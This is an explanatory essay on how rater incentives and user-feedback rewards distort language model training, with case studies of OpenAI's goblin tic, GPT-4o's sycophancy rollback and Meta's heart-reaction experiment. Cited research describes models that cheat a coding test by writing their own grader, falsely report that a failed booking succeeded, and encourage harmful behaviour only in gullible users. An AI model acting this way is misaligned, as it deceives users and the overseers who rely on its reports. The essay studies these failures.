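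Consistency checks also miss reviewers who use the same shortcut every time. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) uses annotators' inconsistency to diagnose whether their labels express valid preferences. A measure of this kind should flag someone who picks answers by coin flip, but not someone who always picks the confident answer, because those choices are perfectly consistent.

Reviewers can make the same errors without cheating or being lazy. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stress on the job may change what reviewers prefer. They write the reward a reviewer sees in an answer as r(x, y | s), where x is the prompt, y the answer and s the reviewer's state, such as their mood and attention. The reward model then fits the average of the choices people make across all these states. If the states vary independently around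 a stable centre, the effect resembles ordinary noise and mostly averages out. If distressing work keeps pushing people in one direction, for example towards answers that offer immediate emotional validation, collecting more labels does not remove the shift.

The shift can persist even if the reviewers never influence each other. Correlated errors make things worse because each new label adds less information. By the standard formula for correlated measurements, the average of 1,000 judgements whose errors correlate at 0.05 is about as precise as the average of 20 independent ones.

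Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis, with five predictions and a pilot study to test it, and make no claim about how any particular deployed model came to behave as it does. They note that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation, with much less from people who compare answers. The strain could carry over if the same workers do both jobs, or arise directly if the answers they compare contain distressing material. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 62% of workers said that their employer offered no mental health support, which is some reason to take the working conditions seriously. But we can't infer from poor conditions which answers people will prefer, or whether their preferences change at all.

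A related conjecture is that people who rate answers to their own prompts reward agreement more than a stranger would. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite research by Sharma and colleagues, who found in existing preference data that responses matching a user's views were more likely to win. When reviewers are also the users, those views are their own, so they are the ones being corrected when an answer disagrees. This applies to anyone who clicks thumbs-up on an answer in a chat app, and to contractors who write a prompt and then rate the replies. To test the conjecture, a company could give the same pairs of answers to reviewers who didn't write the prompts and see whether agreement wins less often. It might not, because some people who ask a question care more about getting the right answer than a stranger would.

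### Reviewers who want to steer the model

Reviewers who are racing a timer usually don't care what the finished model says, but others might, for instance because they want it to favour their politics. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) analyses this second case. It assumes that each of k labellers has a personal reward function, a weighted sum of known features of an answer, and that the developer wants the model with the highest average reward across them. A training method is strategyproof if no labeller can get a model they like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report.

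They show that two existing methods fail this test, and they work out how bad the consequences can be for the one that maximises a cautious estimate of the average reward. In their example, one labeller strongly disagrees with everybody else and exaggerates a preference for a feature that nobody cares about, themselves included. This gives them enough influence to pull the average reward almost to zero, even though a near-maximal reward was available. The researchers constructed this example as a worst case, and a typical dishonest labeller would presumably do less damage.

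However, preventing manipulation can make the model much worse. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labellers, any fully strategyproof method, meaning one that no labeller can manipulate, must in the worst case do at least k times worse than the best model. With ten labellers, that means at most a tenth of the achievable reward. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result about voting. It implies that such a method must either follow one fixed labeller on everything or choose between two fixed options, and so ignores most of what people want.

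Their remedy leaves labellers a small incentive to lie. It estimates each labeller's weights separately, with a margin of error, and takes the median weight for each feature. It then chooses the model whose reward is highest under the most pessimistic weights within those margins. The median limits the effect of exaggeration. If three labellers put weights of 1, 2 and 3 on politeness and the third claims 300, the average rises from 2 to 101 while the median stays at 2.

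With d features and n comparisons per labeller, the remaining incentive to lie shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), apart from logarithmic factors and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the possible models. The shortfall from the best model is at most on the order of

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

with a similar coverage factor on the second term. More labellers reduce the first term but increase the second. To keep the second from growing when the number of labellers doubles, each one has to make four times as many comparisons. The method also needs to know who gave which label, and it assumes that the developer can adjust every feature independently, for instance by making answers warmer without making them longer. For language models that last assumption seems optimistic.

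A median also protects the result only if each person has one vote. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in accounts on Outlier and similar platforms, where account owners in rich countries hire people elsewhere to do the work and split the pay. A man who said he managed a team of these workers complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. Outlier told reporters that every contributor passes an identity check and that it investigates and deactivates suspicious accounts. These workers were after wages, and nothing suggests that they wanted to change a model's opinions, but someone who did could buy extra votes in the same market.

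Strategyproofness would not have stopped the contractor who told Cox about picking the worst answers. That person wanted the model to get worse and voted accordingly, so their votes were honest in the theory's sense.

### Golden questions

Golden questions are tasks with known good answers that a company hides among the ordinary ones. The company compares each reviewer's answers with the known ones, so it can detect a shortcut even if every reviewer takes it.

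Liu and colleagues model this as a game between an employer and an annotator. The employer first announces a contract with a base wage, plus a bonus if the annotator's estimated effort on n golden questions clears a threshold. The annotator, who dislikes both effort and financial risk, then decides how hard to work. The employer sees only the answers, not the effort. Ideally, the employer would dictate the level of effort, and a contract is judged by how close it comes to that ideal.

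If annotators worked at a fixed pace, a few more golden questions would help enormously, because the chance of misjudging someone falls exponentially with n. But annotators respond to the test. Once there are enough questions that careful work almost guarantees the bonus, a bit of slacking costs nearly nothing, so a sensible annotator eases off until they are only just above the threshold. Liu and colleagues show that the safety margin people keep is roughly proportional to √(log n / n), and that the employer's loss compared with the ideal shrinks in proportion to

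1 / √(n log n)

Going from 25 golden questions to 100 therefore cuts the loss by a factor of only about 2.4. A smoother contract, which pays in proportion to the average score on the golden questions, reduces the loss faster, at a rate of 1/n. But unlike the threshold, it doesn't guarantee any particular level of effort.

The theory leads to two criteria for golden questions. Each needs an answer that practically every careful person would give, since otherwise a wrong answer might just be a different opinion. It also has to look like the other questions, or annotators will save their effort for the golden ones.

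To find golden questions with little effort, Liu and colleagues score ordinary pairs of answers with a reward model and keep those where the model is most certain which answer is better. On most of six preference datasets, the model's choices on its most certain 10% of pairs matched the recorded preference more than 90% of the time. Liu and colleagues suggest that human experts could then filter the list. This step is essential in a feedback loop, because a reward model that has already learned to favour confident answers may be most certain about pairs where the confident answer wins. A reviewer who always picks the confident answer would then pass the test. A golden question with a confident answer that is plainly wrong would be better at catching this shortcut.

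The researchers tested the idea on Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. Ninety people each compared nine pairs of answers and picked the safer one in each pair. They earned £1, plus £0.50 if they got both golden questions among the nine right. Half of them saw real golden questions, which looked like all the others. For the other half, the researchers added a line to the same two questions saying which answer to select, as many surveys do. They measured quality by accuracy on the other seven questions.

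| Type of golden question | Accuracy of people who passed | Accuracy of people who failed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like the others | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Contains an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The real golden questions separated careful from careless people better, but the evidence is thin. Each of the seven questions is worth 14 points, so the two differences amount to about 0.8 and 0.5 of a question per person, in groups of 45 that the researchers then split further. In the instructed version, the added line sometimes told people to select the harmful answer, so someone who judged safety conscientiously but missed that line would have failed. Because everyone got golden questions of some kind, the experiment can show how well these questions sort annotators, but not whether they make anyone work harder.

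### When reviewers learn the check

Golden questions also measure reviewers' work, and reviewers can game them. Each question must be shown to many people to justify the effort of making it, so reviewers who compare notes can spot the repeats. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work on this kind of collusion and recommend using a few dozen to a hundred questions, because a smaller set is easier to attack. Reviewers who recognise the golden questions can answer them carefully and rush everything else. The company then sees excellent scores but learns little from them about the labels it trains on.

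The signs that OpenAI's contractors look for can also stop working once people know them. Anyone who learns that em dashes and fast work arouse suspicion can delete the dashes and wait ten minutes before submitting. That explains the rule against telling suspects which signs made them look suspicious.

But secrecy also harms honest workers. Krista Pawloski, a worker on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that platforms justify their silence about suspensions as protection against scammers, but "you don't punish the good people to punish the bad people". A reviewer who never learns why a judgement was wrong can't improve. A worker at GlobalLogic, another contractor for Google, said they had to reach 97% accuracy using written guidance that didn't cover the range of answers workers had to rate. Under those conditions, workers' safest strategy is to guess what the checker wants.

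Automating the check could add a feedback loop of its own. *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents* (Xie and Zhang, 2024) studies applicants, such as prospective students, who adapt to a classifier that decides whom to accept. The developers retrain the classifier partly on its own past decisions. In the paper's model, the acceptance rate rises every round, and it approaches 100% if human labels make up too small a share of the new data. In many of the experiments, this happened with one human label for every twenty from the classifier. The proportion of applicants who are qualified can fall at the same time, depending on how qualifications are distributed.

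The model is about applicants, not labellers, but a similar risk would apply to a fraud detector that treats every reviewer it has cleared as an example of good work. As reviewers adapted to the detector, more of them would pass, and the next version would learn from their labels that such work is fine. Regular human inspection of work that has already passed would help prevent this, but it would also add another layer of people with their own targets.

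### Has reviewers' gaming changed a model?

No one has publicly traced a model's drift to reviewers gaming their own score. The reporting and surveys show that the incentives exist and that some reviewers cut corners, use AI or sabotage their work. They don't show that the resulting labels favoured a particular category, that a reward model learned the preference, or that a model then produced more of it. Where researchers have traced a bias to reviewers, as Shapira and colleagues did with sycophancy, the reviewers may simply have liked the biased answers.

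The effect of any one reviewer can be tiny. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, the quality-control team excluded one of 47 graders, and adding that person's 14 reviews back moved the main result from 72.4% to 72.3%. The graders earned $35 an hour rather than a fee per task, which removes one reason to rush. A shortcut that thousands of reviewers share would matter more, but it would also be hard to see from outside. Liu and colleagues point out that a developer can't judge an annotator by the finished model, because training mixes labels from many sources, some of them AI.

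Companies could check their own records for this effect. When a vendor halves the time allowed per task, as happened to the Gemini rater, many of the same people rate the same kinds of answer under a new incentive. If confident or easily checked answers win more of their mixed pairs in the weeks after the change, but expert judges see no improvement in them, the shorter time limit is the likely cause. A company could then train one reward model on labels from before the change and another on labels from after it, and compare their reward gaps.

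## How did goblins spread through OpenAI's models?

In April 2026 OpenAI explained why its models kept putting goblins into their metaphors. It blamed a reward signal it had designed, and did not mention any raters gaming scores or rushing tasks. The explanation is one of the most detailed public accounts of a reward signal spreading a category of content.

### How OpenAI noticed

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%.

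That made "goblin" 2.75 times as common as before, though the numbers didn't look especially alarming at the time. OpenAI didn't publish the starting rate, but if, for example, one answer in 10,000 had mentioned a goblin before the launch, fewer than three in 10,000 would have done so afterwards.

GPT-5.4 brought a much bigger rise in goblin mentions a few months later, and this time OpenAI connected it to ChatGPT's personalities. These settings change the style of the answers through a system prompt, which is standing instructions the model receives before the user's message. The "Nerdy" prompt told the model to be a playful, wise mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". According to OpenAI, Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many goblin mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

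OpenAI also charted how goblin mentions had changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4:

| Personality | Change in goblin mentions | Multiple of the old rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% | about 40 |
| Quirky | +737% | 8.4 |
| Friendly | +265% | 3.7 |
| Default | +64% | 1.6 |
| Efficient, Professional | fell | below 1 |

Usage figures like these can't establish a cause. The Nerdy prompt encourages whimsy, and people who choose a nerdy assistant may ask about fantasy games more often. But goblins seemed to become more common with each release, so OpenAI suspected that something in its personality training was amplifying them.

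### What the audit compared

Staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to go through outputs that models had written during reinforcement learning and compare those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither word. Comparing outputs within a task kept requests that naturally involve goblins, such as fantasy games, from skewing the results. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out immediately. It favoured the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited.

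The 76.2% figure is the share of datasets in which answers with goblins scored higher. Some secondary accounts misreport it as how much higher those answers scored. It also doesn't measure what fraction of goblin answers scored well. A dataset where answers with goblins scored a hundredth of a point higher counts as much as one where they scored a whole point higher, so the figure suggests that training would encourage goblins but doesn't show how strongly.

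OpenAI didn't say how many datasets it audited. The smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, with goblins ahead in 16. If goblins had no effect on the reward and each dataset were a fair coin flip, they would come out ahead in 16 or more of the 21 about 1.3% of the time. If the signal had been chosen in advance, that would be fairly strong evidence that it favoured goblins. Picking out whichever signal looks worst makes a fluke more likely, but here the one that stood out belonged to the personality already under suspicion.

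The comparison does not show whether the reward favoured the words themselves or the playfulness of the answers containing them. Goblin metaphors probably appear mostly in playful answers, which OpenAI had designed this signal to reward. Scoring pairs of answers that are identical except that one says "goblin" and the other says "bug" would separate the two explanations. Goblins would spread in either case, but a signal that rewards playfulness in general could spread other mannerisms too.

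OpenAI also didn't explain why the reward signal gave creature metaphors higher scores. The signal could have come from a reward model trained on people's choices, or from an automated judge following written instructions. If people's choices were involved, those people may have liked the goblins. OpenAI didn't explain why its models started using creature metaphors either, though it said the habit may have begun before GPT-5.1.

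### Goblins without the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, yet a third of ChatGPT's goblin mentions came from other responses. To find out whether the habit was transferring, OpenAI tracked how often the words appeared during training, both with and without the prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if goblin mentions rose from 1 in 100 answers to 3 in 100 with the prompt, they might have risen from 1 in 5,000 to 3 in 5,000 without it.

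OpenAI concluded that the habit of mentioning goblins had probably transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's other answers. This is plausible because the same network produces both kinds of answer, and an adjustment that makes goblins more likely under one prompt can make them more likely under another. But something else in the same training could also have made goblins more common in both. OpenAI could test this by repeating the training without the Nerdy reward and counting the mentions of goblins, but it hasn't published such a test.

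The figures for released models don't fully fit either. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, goblin mentions grew about 40-fold under Nerdy but only 1.6-fold under the default personality, and they fell under two other personalities. Both findings could be right if, for instance, later training suppressed goblin mentions in ordinary answers, or if the tracking covered only part of the period between the two releases. OpenAI's account doesn't address the difference.

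An experiment with small open models suggests that a habit learned under one prompt doesn't always spread to others. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a model answer ordinary requests under the opening line of the Nerdy prompt, with an added instruction to mention a goblin every time. They then removed the instruction and fine-tuned models on these answers under various system prompts. After training under the Nerdy line alone, goblin mentions were 62 percentage points more common under that line than under other prompts. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread much further. One model mentioned goblins in 56% of answers under that prompt and in 39% under others.

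Earlier training also made a big difference. Some models first had goblin training with no system prompt, then more under a specific prompt. The rates below are averages over three such prompts.

| Goblin training | Answers with goblins under the specific prompt | Answers with goblins under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Specific prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
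| No system prompt, then specific prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Training a fresh model under a specific prompt barely affected its answers under other prompts. In a model whose ordinary answers already contained goblins, the same training raised the rate of goblins under other prompts by about 22 points. Zhao and colleagues explain this with a default persona that influences the model's answers under every prompt, so the behaviour spreads widely if training changes that persona.

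Something similar may have happened in OpenAI's models. If goblins had already entered their ordinary answers, for example through reused training data, further Nerdy training would have spread them more easily. But the goblin experiments trained models to imitate answers that all contained a goblin, while OpenAI's models learned from a reward that favoured answers with goblins.

Zhao and colleagues did use reinforcement learning in another experiment, which looked at a different habit. A model trained under an "expert Python programmer" prompt learned to cheat a coding test by writing its own version of the grader. It cheated in 49.8% of its answers under that prompt, and in 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to. This supports OpenAI's general point that reinforcement learning can spread a behaviour well beyond the prompt under which it was rewarded. It is less clear whether a verbal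 tic spreads as easily.

### Why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. GPT-5.5 never launched with the personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even excluding Nerdy responses. Retiring a personality stops users from choosing its prompt but doesn't undo what a model has already learned, and GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause.

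OpenAI then searched the data it had used for GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning. It found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin", and identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other tics. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

This search is the main evidence that the habit was also spreading through reused outputs, and it is weaker than the evidence for transfer. The search found the words in the data, but OpenAI didn't say how many examples there were, how many its own models had written, or whether a model trained without them would mention goblins less. GPT-5.5 might have learned the habit from those examples, from the Nerdy reward during its own reinforcement learning, or from both. The last part of the loop, in which reused outputs make the next model more prone to the habit, is therefore an inference.

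Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex. When OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked for a unicorn drawn in text characters, the result looked more like a goblin, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

### The repairs

For future models, OpenAI removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered training data containing creature words to keep the models from copying the habit. Neither change could help much with GPT-5.5, which was already trained, so OpenAI added an instruction to its Codex prompt.

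Willison (2026) quoted the instruction on 28 April, the day before OpenAI published its explanation. It told the model never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless this was "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reported that the line appeared twice in the prompt, which OpenAI had posted on the code-sharing site GitHub.

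An instruction like this can hide a habit without removing it from the model. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the goblin ban, for users who wanted it to mention the creatures again. Users could have measured the remaining habit by giving GPT-5.5 the same tasks with and without the ban.

The data filter has a different weakness because it works by searching for words. In *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, Bogdanovici points out that the same reward may have encouraged sentence structures, kinds of joke or a conversational rhythm, which are much harder to search for than "goblin". OpenAI hasn't said whether it looked for any of these. If the Nerdy reward favoured playfulness in general, removing it should stop it from encouraging these patterns too, but a word filter would leave examples of them in the data.

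Zhao and colleagues tested a way to keep a habit from spreading to other prompts without listing the words involved. While they trained a model to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", they penalised changes in how it answered when it had no system prompt. The share of answers mentioning goblins fell from 39.4% to 4.5% under other prompts and stayed at about 60% under the training prompt. This method might suit a personality like Nerdy, where the developer wants the style to appear only under its own prompt, but it wouldn't have reduced goblin mentions under the Nerdy prompt.

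### Did the repair hold?

OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a goblin count for any model trained after the repairs. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li et al., 2026) reviewed evidence up to 1 October 2026 and found few comparable measurements of verbal tics in the newest models. In September, OpenAI published a note on how GPT-6 Sol and Luna communicate, which covers stock terminology, awkward phrasing and unhelpful detail. According to Wu and colleagues, the note gives goals and selected examples but no overall rate for tics. Users would probably have noticed another increase as obvious as GPT-5.5's, but a small one like that after GPT-5.1 could easily go unreported.

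Wu and colleagues propose reporting, for each pattern, both the share of all responses that contain it and the share in which a reader judges it unnecessary or inappropriate. A raw count wouldn't show whether a repair had worked, because a filter that removes every goblin also removes the ones that belong in a fantasy story. If 50 of 10,000 answers mention goblins, 35 of them for no good reason, the two rates are 0.5% and 0.35%. A successful repair would bring the second close to zero and leave the first at about 0.15%. If both fell to zero, the model might have stopped writing about goblins even for people who asked for them.

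## Why did user approval make GPT-4o flatter people, and why did the checks pass it?

OpenAI designed the reward that spread goblins, but a year before it explained the goblins, it had trouble with a reward that came from its users. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, flattered people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. The update had passed OpenAI's checks, and the users who tried it in advance had liked it.

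### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained right away. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports this example in a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI said the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt to reduce this behaviour, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

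OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its more detailed second explanation, on 2 May, said the update had combined several changes, including fresher data, changes to memory (which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations) and a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that examined the update internally reached a similar view, that training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked.

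OpenAI called this an early assessment. It doesn't seem to have published how much weight each reward signal had, or a comparison with the same update trained without the clicks, so outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed.

The new reward can't fully explain the flattery, because the version that OpenAI restored, from late March, flattered people too. Sam Altman, the chief executive, acknowledged on X that the problem went back more than one update and called the result "too sycophant-y", Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. Flattery may start well before preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each stage of training. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only 4 of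 9 comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The study doesn't test OpenAI's explanation, because it covers other models and doesn't measure the effect of adding a reward from live users' clicks. But its results are consistent with the April reward amplifying a tendency that GPT-4o already had.

The case shows the first three links of the loop, from users' preference for agreeable answers to a model that produced more of them. No public evidence indicates that the flattering answers, or users' ratings of them, were used to train a later model.

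### How harmless changes add up

OpenAI tests many small adjustments to its training separately, then combines them into one model. Each of the April changes had looked beneficial by itself, but changes that look beneficial separately can cause problems when combined.

Suppose that 10% of a model's answers flatter the user before reinforcement learning, and that every flattering answer scores 0.5 lower than a plain one on the combined reward signals. Three adjustments each shift this difference by 0.2 in favour of flattery. With optimisation pressure β = 10, training multiplies the odds of flattery by e^(10 × reward difference).

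| Adjustments included | Reward of flattering answers relative to plain ones | Share of flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5 | 0.1% |
| Any one | −0.3 | 0.6% |
| Any two | −0.1 | 3.9% |
| All three | +0.1 | 23% |

A team that tested one adjustment would see flattery rise from about 1 answer in 1,000 to about 6, and might reasonably ignore it. With all three adjustments, flattery appears in about 230 answers in 1,000. The adjustments' effects on the reward simply add up here, but flattery stays rare until the reward for it nearly matches the reward that held it down. Only a test that measures flattery in the combined model would find the problem.

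### What each check measured

OpenAI tested the combined model with offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts. These covered maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. But no evaluation in the launch process tracked sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the launch process. Anthropic, a competitor, had built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

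The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly tested for harm that a malicious user might do with the model's help. They would probably miss harm to a user who isn't malicious, such as someone ChatGPT flatters into quitting a job.

The company then ran A/B tests, giving small groups of users different versions of the model and comparing the results. A version known internally as HH stood out. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

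Only the least formal check raised a doubt. OpenAI has experienced staff spend time talking to each new model, which it calls a "vibe check", and some of them said that this one felt slightly off. OpenAI says that its testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never made it into the formal test results. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good numbers and launched the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

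### An A/B test that repeats the training signal

How much the A/B result should have counted depends on how often a bad update would have got the same result. Suppose a real improvement wins an A/B test 80% of the time, and an update that does nothing useful wins 5% of the time. A win then multiplies the odds that the update is a real improvement rather than a useless one by 16. But an update that just flatters people more might also win 80% of the time, in which case a win doesn't change the odds between flattery and a real improvement.

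OpenAI's A/B tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The company had just added the same kind of click data to the model's training. The other two measures came from different behaviour, but a user who enjoys flattery will probably prefer the flattering answer and come back for more. The tests could therefore confirm that training had made the model more popular, but not that it had made the model better. They would still have caught an update that crashed or answered in the wrong language.

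Meta measured this effect in a published experiment. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would give an answer a heart, or "Love" reaction. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, changing only the weight on hearts and keeping the weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) the same. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

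| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions in the A/B test | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare, so a 28% increase meant about 128 per 100,000 answers, up from 100. The third version was clearly the best by that measure, but it ranked last on helpfulness, as scored by a separate reward model trained on paid annotators' choices. The helpfulness score fell even though its weight in training never changed, because the model could move only a limited distance from its starting point and part of that movement went towards earning hearts. OpenAI may have meant something similar when it said that its primary reward had lost influence.

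People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. So the model learned to say goodbye to people who weren't leaving. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and that it sometimes penalised justified refusals.

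Before this experiment, Han and colleagues had checked the reward model against ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained directly on hearts. Its scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts that those versions had produced in live tests. They take this as a reason to use the score when deciding on releases, alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety. The separate checks matter because, if the reward model predicts the A/B result that well, a model trained to score highly on it will usually do well in the A/B test too.

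### Models that learn whom to flatter

The hearts experiment changed the chatbot's tone for all users. An older experiment suggests that a model can also learn to treat some users differently from others, which would be harder to spot in an average.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on each batch of ratings, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated this for several rounds.

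In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs, and approved of answers that supported the idea. Within a few rounds the model was encouraging them. In another, the model had to book a trip with a tool that always failed, and the user couldn't see the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

At first every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy, so the researchers repeated that experiment with a mixed population. Some users had background details suggesting they were gullible or overdependent, and these users approved of harmful encouragement. The rest were independent and disapproved of it. Even when only 2% of users were in the gullible group, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The other 98% rarely saw the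 harmful encouragement, so their ratings couldn't correct it.

The usual remedies only partly worked. Mixing in standard safety data had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but with the failing booking tool, the model switched from lying to the subtler tactic of talking users out of the trip, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

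The harmful models often scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. When 2% of users were gullible, the difference disappeared. A company could therefore add a general sycophancy test to its launch process, as OpenAI promised to do, and still miss flattery aimed at a small group.

Williams and colleagues' experiment involved no real users, and its models are small and old by now. The gullible users were also easy to recognise from their descriptions, although the result held when the descriptions didn't call them gullible. The experiment is good evidence that training on approval can produce this kind of targeting, but it doesn't show how often this happens in commercial chatbots.

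### Do people rate flattery higher?

People usually approve more of flattering answers, but the effect varies a lot, and more flattery doesn't always earn more approval. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic model's answers 9% higher in quality than a non-sycophantic model's, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then picked the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic AI got 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

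Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared different amounts of flattery by giving OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini four personas. One was told to put accuracy first, one had no special instructions, and two were told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. When simulated users kept pushing wrong answers, the accurate persona ended up correct 82% of the time, the ordinary one 60% and the strongly sycophantic one 9%. Then 200 people each discussed topics such as a four-day working week with one of the four personas. They rated their satisfaction at 3.8 out of 5 for the accurate persona and 4.4 for the ordinary one. The two sycophantic personas did no better than the ordinary one.

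So people marked down the persona that challenged them, but didn't reward flattery beyond the model's usual level, which was already high. The accurate persona may also have lost points for its tone, since the instructions changed tone and agreement together. The researchers also measured accuracy and satisfaction in different tasks. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) supports the idea that the kind of flattery matters, since people respond well to excitement but not to obsequiousness. If users noticed the excitement first and the obsequiousness only after a few days, this might help explain why HH pleased its test users and then annoyed so many people. That's speculation, and the loudest complaints may not have represented most users.

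Existing preference data is similarly mixed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how agreeable the answers were in three datasets of human choices. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two models' answers, the two answers were equally agreeable in about half the comparisons. In the rest, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time, close to the 62% that was enough for praise to take over in the retraining example.

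Much of this preference came from cases where the user had a valid point. But when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the winning answer was the more agreeable one 23 percentage points more often than it was the less agreeable one. In Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by annotators in five countries, the difference for such claims was −2 points. Live users voting for whatever they like seem to reward misplaced agreement more than annotators working on a dataset about values do, although the two groups also saw different prompts and answers.

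### What users can and can't judge

There is still a good case for listening to users. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Han and colleagues argue that paid annotators follow guidelines that may not match what people want from a chatbot, and annotators can't know whether an answer solved the user's problem. Users' ratings also correlate with continued use. In Meta's data, users whose share of hearted answers on their first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. This doesn't show that better answers made them stay, and people can keep coming back to something that isn't good for them.

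Ratings are limited because users judge what they can see at the time. The simulated traveller who was told the booking had succeeded had no reason to complain until later. Real ratings of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, show the same limit. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) classified more than 500,000 user-rated interactions to find conversations that could leave someone with false beliefs, or in which someone handed moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI. These conversations got a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

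Ratings were well below average when there were signs that people had acted on the AI's words against their own values, for example by sending a message it wrote and regretting it. But ratings stayed above average when there were signs that people had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a better answer, so the data can't prove that the risky behaviour caused the approval.

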